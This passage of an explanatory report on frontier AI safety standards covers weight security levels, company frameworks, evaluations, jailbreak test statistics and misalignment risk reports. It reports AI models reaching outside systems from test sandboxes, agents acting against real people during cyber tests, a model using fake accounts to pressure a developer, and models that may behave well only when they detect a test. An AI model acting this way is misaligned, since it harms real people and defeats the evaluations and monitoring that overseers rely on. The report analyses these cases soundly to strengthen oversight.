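| Hold back a model that is too risky | California: only if the company's own framework includes it | EU Code: yes, by the company's own criteria | Deployment, 9 of 12; development, 8 of 12 |
| Publish a framework | California | EU Code: a summary, if necessary | 12 of the 20 companies that promised one |
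| Report on each new model | California: public summary | EU Code: full report to the AI Office | Not counted |
| Get an outside assessment | Illinois: yearly audit | EU Code: evaluators, with exceptions; accord: auditor; Paris Call: "where appropriate" | Some form of accountability in 12 of 12 |
| Report serious incidents | EU: "without undue delay"; California: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; New York: 72 hours | EU Code: 2 to 15 days; Paris Call: shared alerts | Not counted |

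## How must a developer protect model weights and internal systems?

Most of Halden's safeguards run on Halden's own servers, so they protect the public only as long as nobody else has a copy of Halden-3. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024), concentrates on the weights because someone who steals them avoids needing the training data, methods and enormous amount of computing power required to reproduce a frontier model. The thief needs little more than enough computing power to run it.

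Besides the weights, a developer needs to protect its training methods, which could help a rival build a similar model, and its internal accounts, code and tools, which could lead an intruder to the methods or the weights. An intruder could also sabotage a model by tampering with its training data. Possible attackers range from hobbyists to foreign intelligence services, and include company insiders. A defense that stops a hobbyist may not slow an intelligence service, so a promise to keep weights "secure" means little unless the company specifies which attackers it expects to stop.

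### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Typical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, software updates, access logs |
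| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but much better access | Fewer people with access to the weights, restricted software interfaces, an insider threat program |
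| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, isolated storage, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The benchmark also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of secret flaws in several products.

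These measures are expert estimates. RAND interviewed about 30 specialists, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and matched defenses to the attackers who could plausibly use each method. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and others called that unnecessary or impossible. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It said its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

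The attacker classes also depend on what people can do with a given budget, which AI is changing. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable. If ten criminals with good AI agents can do what used to take 100 people, a company might no longer be safe from criminals even with every SL3 measure in place.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the levels to training methods. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given language model performance about every eight months, so a thief who takes the best methods could save years of work. Methods are also harder to guard than weights, because a researcher can give away a valuable technique in one sentence at a conference, while weights are several terabytes of numbers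 that nobody can memorize.

The main proposed defense is compartmentalization, where each employee knows only the parts of the work that they need. This hinders research, because people in the field make progress by talking to each other. At the two highest security levels, a company may also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

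The other extension, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turns SL5 into a draft standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

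### What the EU Code, companies and California require

Under the EU AI Office's Code, Halden must write down a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders, "non-state external threats" and any others it expects. The glossary defines the non-state attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, which matches RAND's third class of attacker apart from the currency. The minimum is therefore close to SL3, although the Code doesn't require any RAND level. Halden only has to explain in its model report how far its measures align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's.

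The Code does not say whether Halden must plan for foreign governments. Halden could leave them out only if it did not expect them to be a threat, which would be hard to defend. The US intelligence community's 2024 threat assessment identified AI as a priority target for foreign intelligence services, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

The security measures are much more definite than the Code's safety measures, which are only examples. Each security measure has an objective and a default way to meet it, and a developer that does something else has to show that its alternative achieves the same objective. Among other things, Halden must:

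- keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights;
- encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security;
- check at least every six months which people and programs have access;
- harden the software interfaces to the weights, for example by limiting how much data they can output;
- run background checks on employees and contractors who might get access;
- keep models in sandboxes (isolated environments) so that they cannot copy themselves out;
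- check training data for signs of tampering.

Some of the most important measures have escape clauses. Halden needs regular outside security reviews only if its internal expertise is inadequate, and Halden itself judges whether it is. The whole commitment also lapses for any model less capable than one the public can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could get a better model for free.

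Company frameworks are usually vaguer. Of the 12 that METR compared at the end of 2025, only Naver's left out the security of weights. Companies generally promise to resist more sophisticated attackers as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI promised "appropriate security controls" for models with High capability while they are still in development, which is sensible because weights can be stolen before release. Gekker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's framework goes further, specifying confidential computing (a hardware protection described below) for the company's highest-risk models.

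California's law requires Halden to describe how it secures unreleased model weights, but does not specify which attackers it must defend against. A company that protected its weights only against amateur attackers could therefore comply by disclosing that.

| Document | Attacker it aims to stop | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | A ten-person criminal group, insiders (including AI models) and anyone else the developer expects | SL3, or higher if the developer expects states |
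| Company frameworks, end of 2025 | More sophisticated thieves as the model's abilities grow | Depends on the company and model |
| California's SB 53 | Whomever the developer chooses | None |
| SL5 draft standard | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

### What ordinary security standards contribute

People often regard security standards for frontier AI as more mature than safety standards, because companies were protecting secrets long before they had AI models. ISO/IEC 27001 sets out how an organization should manage information security, and outside auditors can certify that it does. NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's catalog of security controls, which range from passwords to door locks. Developers who test models for dangerous biological abilities have no similar body of earlier standards to build on.

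Much of existing security practice carries over to protecting model weights. SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. For SL3, RAND points to NIST SP 800-171, which covers contractors that hold sensitive government information. For SL4, it points to FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's main baselines for unclassified cloud services. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, so a company that already uses that catalog can look at just what SL5 adds or changes. They took their building requirements from the rules for rooms where US officials handle classified intelligence. Many of these controls are also easy to check. For example, two auditors who look at the same list of accounts should agree on which ones lack multifactor authentication.

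An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate reveals little about which attackers a company can stop. The standard leaves each organization to assess its own risks, so two developers could hold the same certificate even if only one has prepared for organized crime. RAND notes that general security frameworks have moved toward such flexibility. This is reasonable when a company bears most of the losses from a breach, but less so when a stolen model could help someone attack the public, because the company then has too little reason to pay for the protection the public needs.

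Even organizations with long experience in security have not been able to protect themselves reliably against states. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among those that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. A frontier developer that copied their practices perfectly would have the same weaknesses.

### Where the old standards run out

Halden has to load its weights onto a large number of chips and use them constantly, whereas a bank can lock an encrypted backup in a vault and rarely touch it. The chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them, which leaves the weights less protected during use. Confidential computing reduces this exposure. The processor decrypts the weights only inside an isolated area and provides cryptographic proof of which program is running there.

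RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next step, though in mid-2024 RAND called it "nascent and not production-ready". Large cloud providers and chip makers now offer versions of it. Microsoft is building systems for AI with OpenAI, and Amazon is doing the same with Anthropic. Gekker and colleagues still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Most of the work covers models that are answering users rather than models in training, although training exposes equally valuable data and methods. The EU Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", which seems about right for a technology at this stage.

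The large size of model weights can help protect them, because a limit on outbound bandwidth makes them slow to copy. Suppose Halden-3 takes up two terabytes, and a hardware device limits everything leaving the secure area to one megabit per second. Copying the weights out would take about six months. The same connection could carry around 40 pages of text every second, which is plenty for a small research team but far too little to serve millions of customers. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would get in the way of legitimate work. The SL5 draft includes a limit of this kind and requires staff to move anything larger on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

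An AI agent may have the same access to code and documents as an employee, but Halden can't check its background or deter it with the threat of prison. The EU Code counts AI models as possible insiders and relies mainly on sandboxes to contain them. Anthropic has disclosed four cases of Claude models getting from test environments into other companies' systems, which suggests that developers should not trust sandboxes too much. The SL5 draft recognizes that a model might sabotage research or copy itself out, but version 0.1 has no measures specific to this threat. The draft argues that defenses against states overlap substantially with those needed against such a model.

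An agent can also leak secrets without hostile intent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access might show an employee material from a project they have no permission to see. The company then has to control what the assistant can read for each employee, as well as what each employee can open directly. In Gekker and colleagues' agenda, experts ranked permission rules for AI agents as their third most important priority.

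A developer that uses specialized chips depends on its suppliers for some of its security. According to Thiergart and colleagues, some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor, and chip makers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Halden cannot fix this with a better policy, because new security features take years to develop and a developer has to persuade the chip maker to add them while the design is still open. One proposed solution is a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside. Gekker and colleagues think it is probably several years from production. Estimates of how long it would take to make such a device resist tampering by a state range from 18 months to four years.

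The SL5 draft sets five tiers of staff vetting, the strictest of which include interviews with the employee and with references. It leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough without government help. It also leaves open whether anyone can reliably detect material that attackers have planted in outside data to corrupt a model, so it requires companies to isolate and screen new data and to invest in better detection.

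The argument that security standards are more mature than safety standards therefore holds up to about SL3, except for AI agents. Above that level, developers are trying to stop attackers who have defeated the security of much older institutions, and some of the planned defenses rely on hardware that nobody sells yet.

### How to close the gaps

The 2026 agenda gives the fullest account of what is missing. Gekker and colleagues interviewed senior experts, held a 14-person workshop to score the priorities, and had specialists write up each one. They found that organizations and regulators lack practical ways to check whether a company complies with AI security standards. Ordinary audit procedures do not cover some AI-specific risks, and there are no reliable testing tools for many AI-specific attacks.

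In red-teaming, a friendly team attacks a company to find its weaknesses. Companies can buy exercises that imitate criminals and some state groups, but no commercial service can fully imitate the best-resourced states. A company that passes such a test may therefore have learned little about whether it meets SL5. Gekker and colleagues propose government-run exercises that draw on real intelligence, with agreed specifications for the team's skills, budget and permissions. They also want a way to make sure the company fixes what the team finds.

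Three of the paper's authors would profit from its recommendations because they work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and security audits to frontier developers. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The field is also small. Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav and RAND's Sella Nevo worked on both the 2024 report and this agenda, so agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. The gaps seem real, since the SL5 draft lists several similar ones as open questions, though some of the same people contributed to that draft too.

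Gekker and colleagues advise drafters of standards to begin with a grid that has the parts of an AI system (hardware, networks, models, data) on one side and security objectives, such as isolation and supervision, on the other. The drafters can then decide which controls belong in each cell and notice the empty ones. Backup hardware, for example, may be worth its cost only for critical infrastructure, while every system should isolate its software components from one another.

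An assessor should be able to measure whether a company meets each requirement. "Adequately protect the weights" is too vague for that, but a monitoring standard could specify how quickly the system must detect an intrusion and how many false alarms are acceptable. Drafters should also involve the engineers who will implement the standard and get threat information from governments and large companies, because published research covers only a fraction of real attacks. They should review the standard regularly and specify what a company should do about threats the standard does not yet cover.

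Companies can improve their scores without becoming safer, so the agenda also calls for studies of whether different assessors reach the same result and whether companies that score well have fewer incidents. Without such studies, a security standard could set detailed requirements that don't improve safety.

### Which levels do developers actually meet?

The speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* said that developers' security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and could offer only a personal estimate. Neither the EU Code nor California's law requires a developer to publish its level. Halden's public summary of its model report can leave out anything that would weaken its security. Keeping particular defenses secret is reasonable, but an outside assessor could confirm that a company meets SL3 without giving attackers much help.

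The public evidence is indirect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues guess that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. A task force hopes to make SL5, the highest level, achievable by 2028 or 2029, so it presumably does not think anyone has reached it. RAND also cites permanent leaks of models from Meta and Mistral, and ranks at least one of those models among the best available at the time.

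The most specific evidence comes from the same talk, in which the speaker said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common. RAND's benchmark for SL2 allows weights only on servers, so any developer that still permits this practice falls short of SL2 on that point. The EU Code's minimum is roughly one level above SL2.

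## Which requirements rest on tested methods, and which do not?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of the same 12 companies that METR compared. METR identified which elements each framework contained, whereas the SaferAI researchers graded how fully each company had committed itself, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

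A criterion scored 0% if the framework never mentioned it, 50% if the company addressed it decently but left important gaps, and 100% if the commitment was exemplary. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the study's four dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results.

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, was third with 24%, and Cohere was last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion would score 54%.

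| Dimension | Median | Best company | Copying the best of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and security) | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

The medians are close together, so the last column is more informative. A company that wanted better governance could copy most of the practices it needs from its competitors. In analysis and evaluation, a company that copied everything its competitors do would still score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this work may require practices that people are still developing. That explains only part of the low score, because companies also lose points for not doing easy things, such as writing down how much risk they would accept.

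The researchers judge a practice that began in 2023 by the standards of industries like aviation, which had decades of accidents to learn from. They accept that this benchmark is "aspirational" and that low scores may be natural in a young field, but they use it because regulators, investors and the public may expect these documents to provide the assurance they get from other dangerous industries. This is a good reason, especially now that California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. Frontier developers also can't rely on learning from accidents if a single one could be catastrophic. The field's youth is a reason to give less weight to the overall percentages, which depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria and weights. It hardly affects the gap between 18% and 54%, which a company could have closed by adopting what its competitors had already written.

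A bigger weakness is that the study grades documents. A company can have good practices it never wrote down, or write promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model and its test results) after committing to share evaluation results. The study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch, which considers much more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. The study's scores predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

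### What company frameworks and ISO standards each lack

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, compares frameworks with the standards that older industries use. It covers five frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The standards include ISO 31000, which covers risk management in any organization, ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI, and ISO/IEC Guide 51, which explains how to include safety in a standard.

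The frameworks were ahead in some respects. They name particular dangers, set capability thresholds and specify when to test. Some also include procedures for reporting serious incidents, which none of those three documents explicitly addresses, and provide for outsiders to stress-test safeguards, which standards rarely mention.

But the frameworks often leave out the reasoning that connects these parts. They may not explain what the company means by "risk", why it set a threshold where it did, or what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. Most are also vague or silent about whether the people responsible will have enough staff and money. The ISO standards call for all of this, but only in abstract terms.

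Even standards differ on what "risk" means. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, so it can include opportunities, while Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore follow ISO 31000 conscientiously while mainly protecting its own business. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

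That paper also sorts the field's unsolved problems by cause, which helps to show what a standard can do about them:

- **Scientists don't agree on a method.** For example, nobody has a generally accepted way to show that a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability, and not because it held back or the testers didn't try hard enough.
- **Frontier AI practice conflicts with established risk management.** Measuring marginal risk is an example, because an aviation regulator limits the total.
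- **People know what to do but don't do it.** Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Yet the median framework in SaferAI's study scored 0% on having a dedicated risk officer, and seven of the 12 scored 0% on internal audit.

A standard can fix poor implementation by requiring the practice, but if no reliable method exists, the requirement may produce only paperwork. Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area with few listed problems is not necessarily mature, since researchers may not have explored it enough to know what the problems are.

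The three works agree on a lot, but SaferAI staff contributed to all of them, so they don't amount to three independent opinions.

### Threat models

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, what steps they would take and where an AI model could help. Most of the later work depends on it, because testers who don't know which step stops most would-be attackers can't tell which ability to test for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, treats threat modeling as the foundation of capability testing. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes threat modeling as an iterative process, usually done with help from experts in the relevant field.

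Of 12 companies, only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways in their frameworks, according to Stelling and colleagues. In one of Meta's scenarios, AI carries out an entire attack on a fully patched corporate network, from breaking in to stealing the company's most important secrets, for much less than criminals would charge. xAI set out five steps in designing a biological or chemical weapon. None of the 12 published probabilities or severity scores for its threat models, and none committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it hadn't already thought of.

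Cohere left autonomy and self-replication out of its framework partly because the methods for studying them were immature. But a danger can be serious even when the evidence about it is weak, and a company that excludes risks for this reason will tend to leave out the newest ones, which older standards are least likely to cover.

Threat models can be fairly specific, so they do reasonably well on the first test of maturity. They do worse on the second because the worst events they describe haven't happened. An expert can judge whether a pathway is plausible, but there is little data to show whether an attacker would choose it.

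### Capability evaluations

Capability evaluations are more developed. Companies, government institutes and specialist organizations run them, and governments have started to agree on how to do them. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that an international network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. The network's ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

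Even so, developers use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum itself calls the science of measuring AI safety "still relatively immature."

These tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model breaks into a realistic test network, it clearly has that ability, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation. But a developer that wants to release a model usually has to show that the model lacks an ability. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for explaining its elicitation methods, the best score of the 12.

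Deciding how often to test is an easier problem. Naver promised to run tests every three months, or whenever performance increased sixfold, and Anthropic set intervals in both time and computing power. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on this criterion, although nothing seems to prevent them from copying Naver's rule.

A newer problem is that the tests themselves can cause harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AISI gave agents internet access, to mirror the tools an attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming them, it tightened its internet access controls, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them.

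Anthropic's own incidents show how hard it is to check test records afterwards. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, describes four incidents, all in cyber evaluations built by the same partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It noticed only while collecting material for METR that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

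Preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to the incident it had missed, which is good evidence for letting outsiders see the records. The case also suggests that the EU Code's five random samples per evaluation would rarely reveal an incident this uncommon, though they are useful for spotting a badly designed test.

### Thresholds and acceptance criteria

In SaferAI's study, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was more specific. A model would cross it if it produced a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months.

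It can still be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold is probably less precise than the UK government's 2023 guidance recommended, since even an assessor with unusually good access could conclude only that the models might have crossed it.

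A threshold also gives little protection if the company can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber abilities. Stelling and colleagues report that the final framework left them out.

Acceptance criteria are even less developed. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and none described a process for deciding this. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI used lower figures of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for its thresholds for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) because it considered those thresholds exploratory.

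OpenAI could complete its definition by adding "less than one chance in 10,000 per year", which requires no new science. But it would then have to show that it met the limit, and existing methods are probably too weak for that. A company has little reason to voluntarily adopt a limit that it can't show it meets and that its competitors don't have to meet.

Lawmakers have noticed the gap too. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in how the country deals with AI risks, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

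### What can 300 clean tests prove?

Suppose Halden trains Halden-3 to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. Its testers try 300 jailbreaks, and none works. Halden wants to tell the AI Office how often the safeguard fails, but these tests don't show that it never does. A safeguard that failed once in every 1,000 attempts would still have about a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests.

The usual solution is to find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the results. Let *p* be the chance that one jailbreak succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% upper bound, Halden finds the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

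(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 tests with no successful jailbreak, Halden can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/300, or 1%, if the assumptions hold. One successful jailbreak among the 300 would raise this upper bound to about 1.6%.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean tests needed |
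|---|---|
| Below 10% | about 30 |
| Below 1% | about 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| Below 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

Aircraft makers show they meet their one-in-a-billion limit by combining test data on individual parts with an analysis of how those parts could fail together, rather than by flying three billion test hours. Nobody can yet break down a model's refusals into parts with known failure rates, so Halden has to rely much more on testing the whole system.

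A 1% failure rate may also be far too high. If people seeking biological weapons sent Halden-3 10,000 requests in a year, 100 requests could succeed. Yet Stelling and colleagues found no company that had committed to even a measurable limit such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside verification of these safeguards, and both left it optional.

Adversaries weaken the result further by breaking the assumptions behind the calculation. If Halden's 300 jailbreaks are minor variations on ten ideas, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent tests. Ten clean tests support only a claim of "below 26%".

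Attackers can also try repeatedly. If the true success rate is 0.5%, which is within Halden's 1% bound, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Once a jailbreak works, the attacker can reuse it or post it online, and the success rate for anyone who copies it may be close to 100% until Halden fixes it. Monitoring and account bans make repeated attempts harder, but Halden would need to test those too. A good test therefore has to include people who invent new attacks, and Halden has to repeat it after release.

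The calculation also assumes that Halden-3 behaves the same way in testing and in ordinary use, which may be false if the model can recognize tests. If it behaves well only when it detects a test, 300,000 clean results would not show how it behaves in ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind would not help. This matters most for loss of control, where testers want to know what a model would do with real opportunities to cause harm.

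The problem already affects how experts interpret results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on an AISI evaluation in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. The lower rate of bad behavior in the test is compatible with both explanations, which have very different implications for safety.

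The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit very concerned about human extinction from AI, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that AI differs in a basic way from mature fields, where the system under assessment cannot actively subvert the assessment. A bridge, for example, cannot behave better during an inspection. MIRI examined frameworks from 2023 to early 2025, so some of its detailed criticisms may be out of date, but this one applies to any framework that relies on behavioral tests.

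### Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe

A developer has to combine all this evidence into an overall judgment about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the more detailed attempts. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Another is that they are "very unlikely" to have a kind of severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about and that extends across many situations. A third is that if such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

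Anthropic supports its claim about unknown misalignment with its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and direct assessments of how they behave. This is much better than the single word "moderate" that the EU Code would allow, because a critic can see which claim the argument depends on most and challenge it. Anthropic also says the argument could be wrong if evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes, or if capabilities or tendencies change suddenly as models get bigger.

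METR staff criticized Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

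This matters more than the agreement about the current level of risk. An argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model. If the same methods would probably have produced a reassuring answer even at a higher level of risk, that answer is not very informative. Likelihood estimates therefore do badly on the second test of maturity, even though Anthropic set out its reasoning carefully.

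Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" because they relied entirely on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. For the November review of automated research, METR had much better access and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Outside checking seems to be improving quickly, though METR still depended on the company's cooperation.

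### Models used inside the company

Many safety measures take effect when a company releases a model, but employees may have been using it for months by then. Internal agents may also have access to code, training systems and other models that customers never see. In its discussion of misalignment, Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use. If that is right, a standard that begins at release does not cover the more important part of this risk.

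California, New York and the EU Code all ask developers to address internal use of their models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes a common format so that a company could write one report for all three. This would save developers some work and make their reports easier to compare, but it would not by itself show that the safeguards in those reports work.

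There is little evidence about the safeguards. Stelling and colleagues looked for processes that would provide positive evidence against loss of control, and the median score was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Anthropic's risk report covers measures that are more concrete, including sandboxes, reviews of code changes, and automated monitoring of internal use. METR's doubts about that monitoring suggest that a company can have a control without knowing how much it catches.

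AISI considers this area urgent. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) states that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI calls for new technical practices and controls in response. It plans to work with developers on best practices that could later inform formal technical standards, and is not trying to impose requirements on them.

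AISI's changes to its own evaluations show what some mature requirements in this area could look like. An outsider can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, whether someone monitors a test while it runs, and how quickly that person can stop it. These controls don't depend on knowing whether a model is misaligned, so a standard could already specify them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of gaps includes controls on internal deployment, training and containment, as well as independent verification of safety claims.

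### How mature is each requirement?

The table applies the four tests of maturity to each component. For comparison, it includes model-weight security up to RAND's SL3, because ordinary security standards already cover much of it.

| Component | Specific? | Tested method? | Widely practiced? | Open to outside checks? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Sometimes | Little data to test them against | Yes, but few companies publish scenarios | Rarely | Poor implementation; no agreed way to find unknown risks |
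| Capability evaluations | Often | Good at showing an ability, weak at ruling one out | Yes | Sometimes | No consensus on how much elicitation is enough |
| Capability thresholds | Rarely | Link to actual harm is largely untested | Yes | Partly | Conflict with established risk management |
| Safeguard testing | No numerical targets | Useful for known attacks, weak for new ones | Yes, with varying rigor | Rarely | No consensus on how to allow for adversaries |
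| Likelihood estimates | Rarely | No | No | Beginning, with the developer's permission | No consensus on method |
| Acceptance criteria | No | A choice, so testing cannot settle it | No | Little to check | Conflict with established risk management |
| Internal use: reporting | Increasingly | A common format exists as a proposal | Required by some laws and the EU Code | Mostly by regulators | Poor implementation |
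| Internal use: controls | Containment could be | Partly for containment, weak for detecting misalignment | Unclear | Rarely | No consensus on detecting misalignment |
| Weight security up to SL3 | Yes | Mostly, except for AI agents | Unclear | Possible, but developers don't publish their levels | Poor implementation |

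## Who has the expertise to write the requirements?

No single profession knows enough to write a good frontier AI standard. Suppose a drafter starts with the sentence "A developer must not release a model that gives novices too much help with making a dangerous pathogen." Turning it into a requirement that Halden could follow and an outsider could check would take at least five kinds of knowledge.

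| Knowledge | What it adds to this requirement | Who has most of it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How models are trained and behave | How to bring out everything the model can do | Developers | They profit from releasing the model |
| How to test models | How many novices to recruit, what to compare them with, and what a failure shows | Independent evaluators, government institutes, developers, some academics | Outsiders usually need the developer's permission |
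| How attackers and weapons programs work | Which steps stop most people who try | Security agencies, specialist scientists, security companies | Much of it is secret |
| How other industries manage safety | How to set a limit, and who must sign off | Regulators, engineers and academics in fields such as aviation | Few of them have worked with frontier models |
| How to draft an enforceable text | What to write instead of "too much help" | Standards professionals, lawyers | They depend on others for the content |

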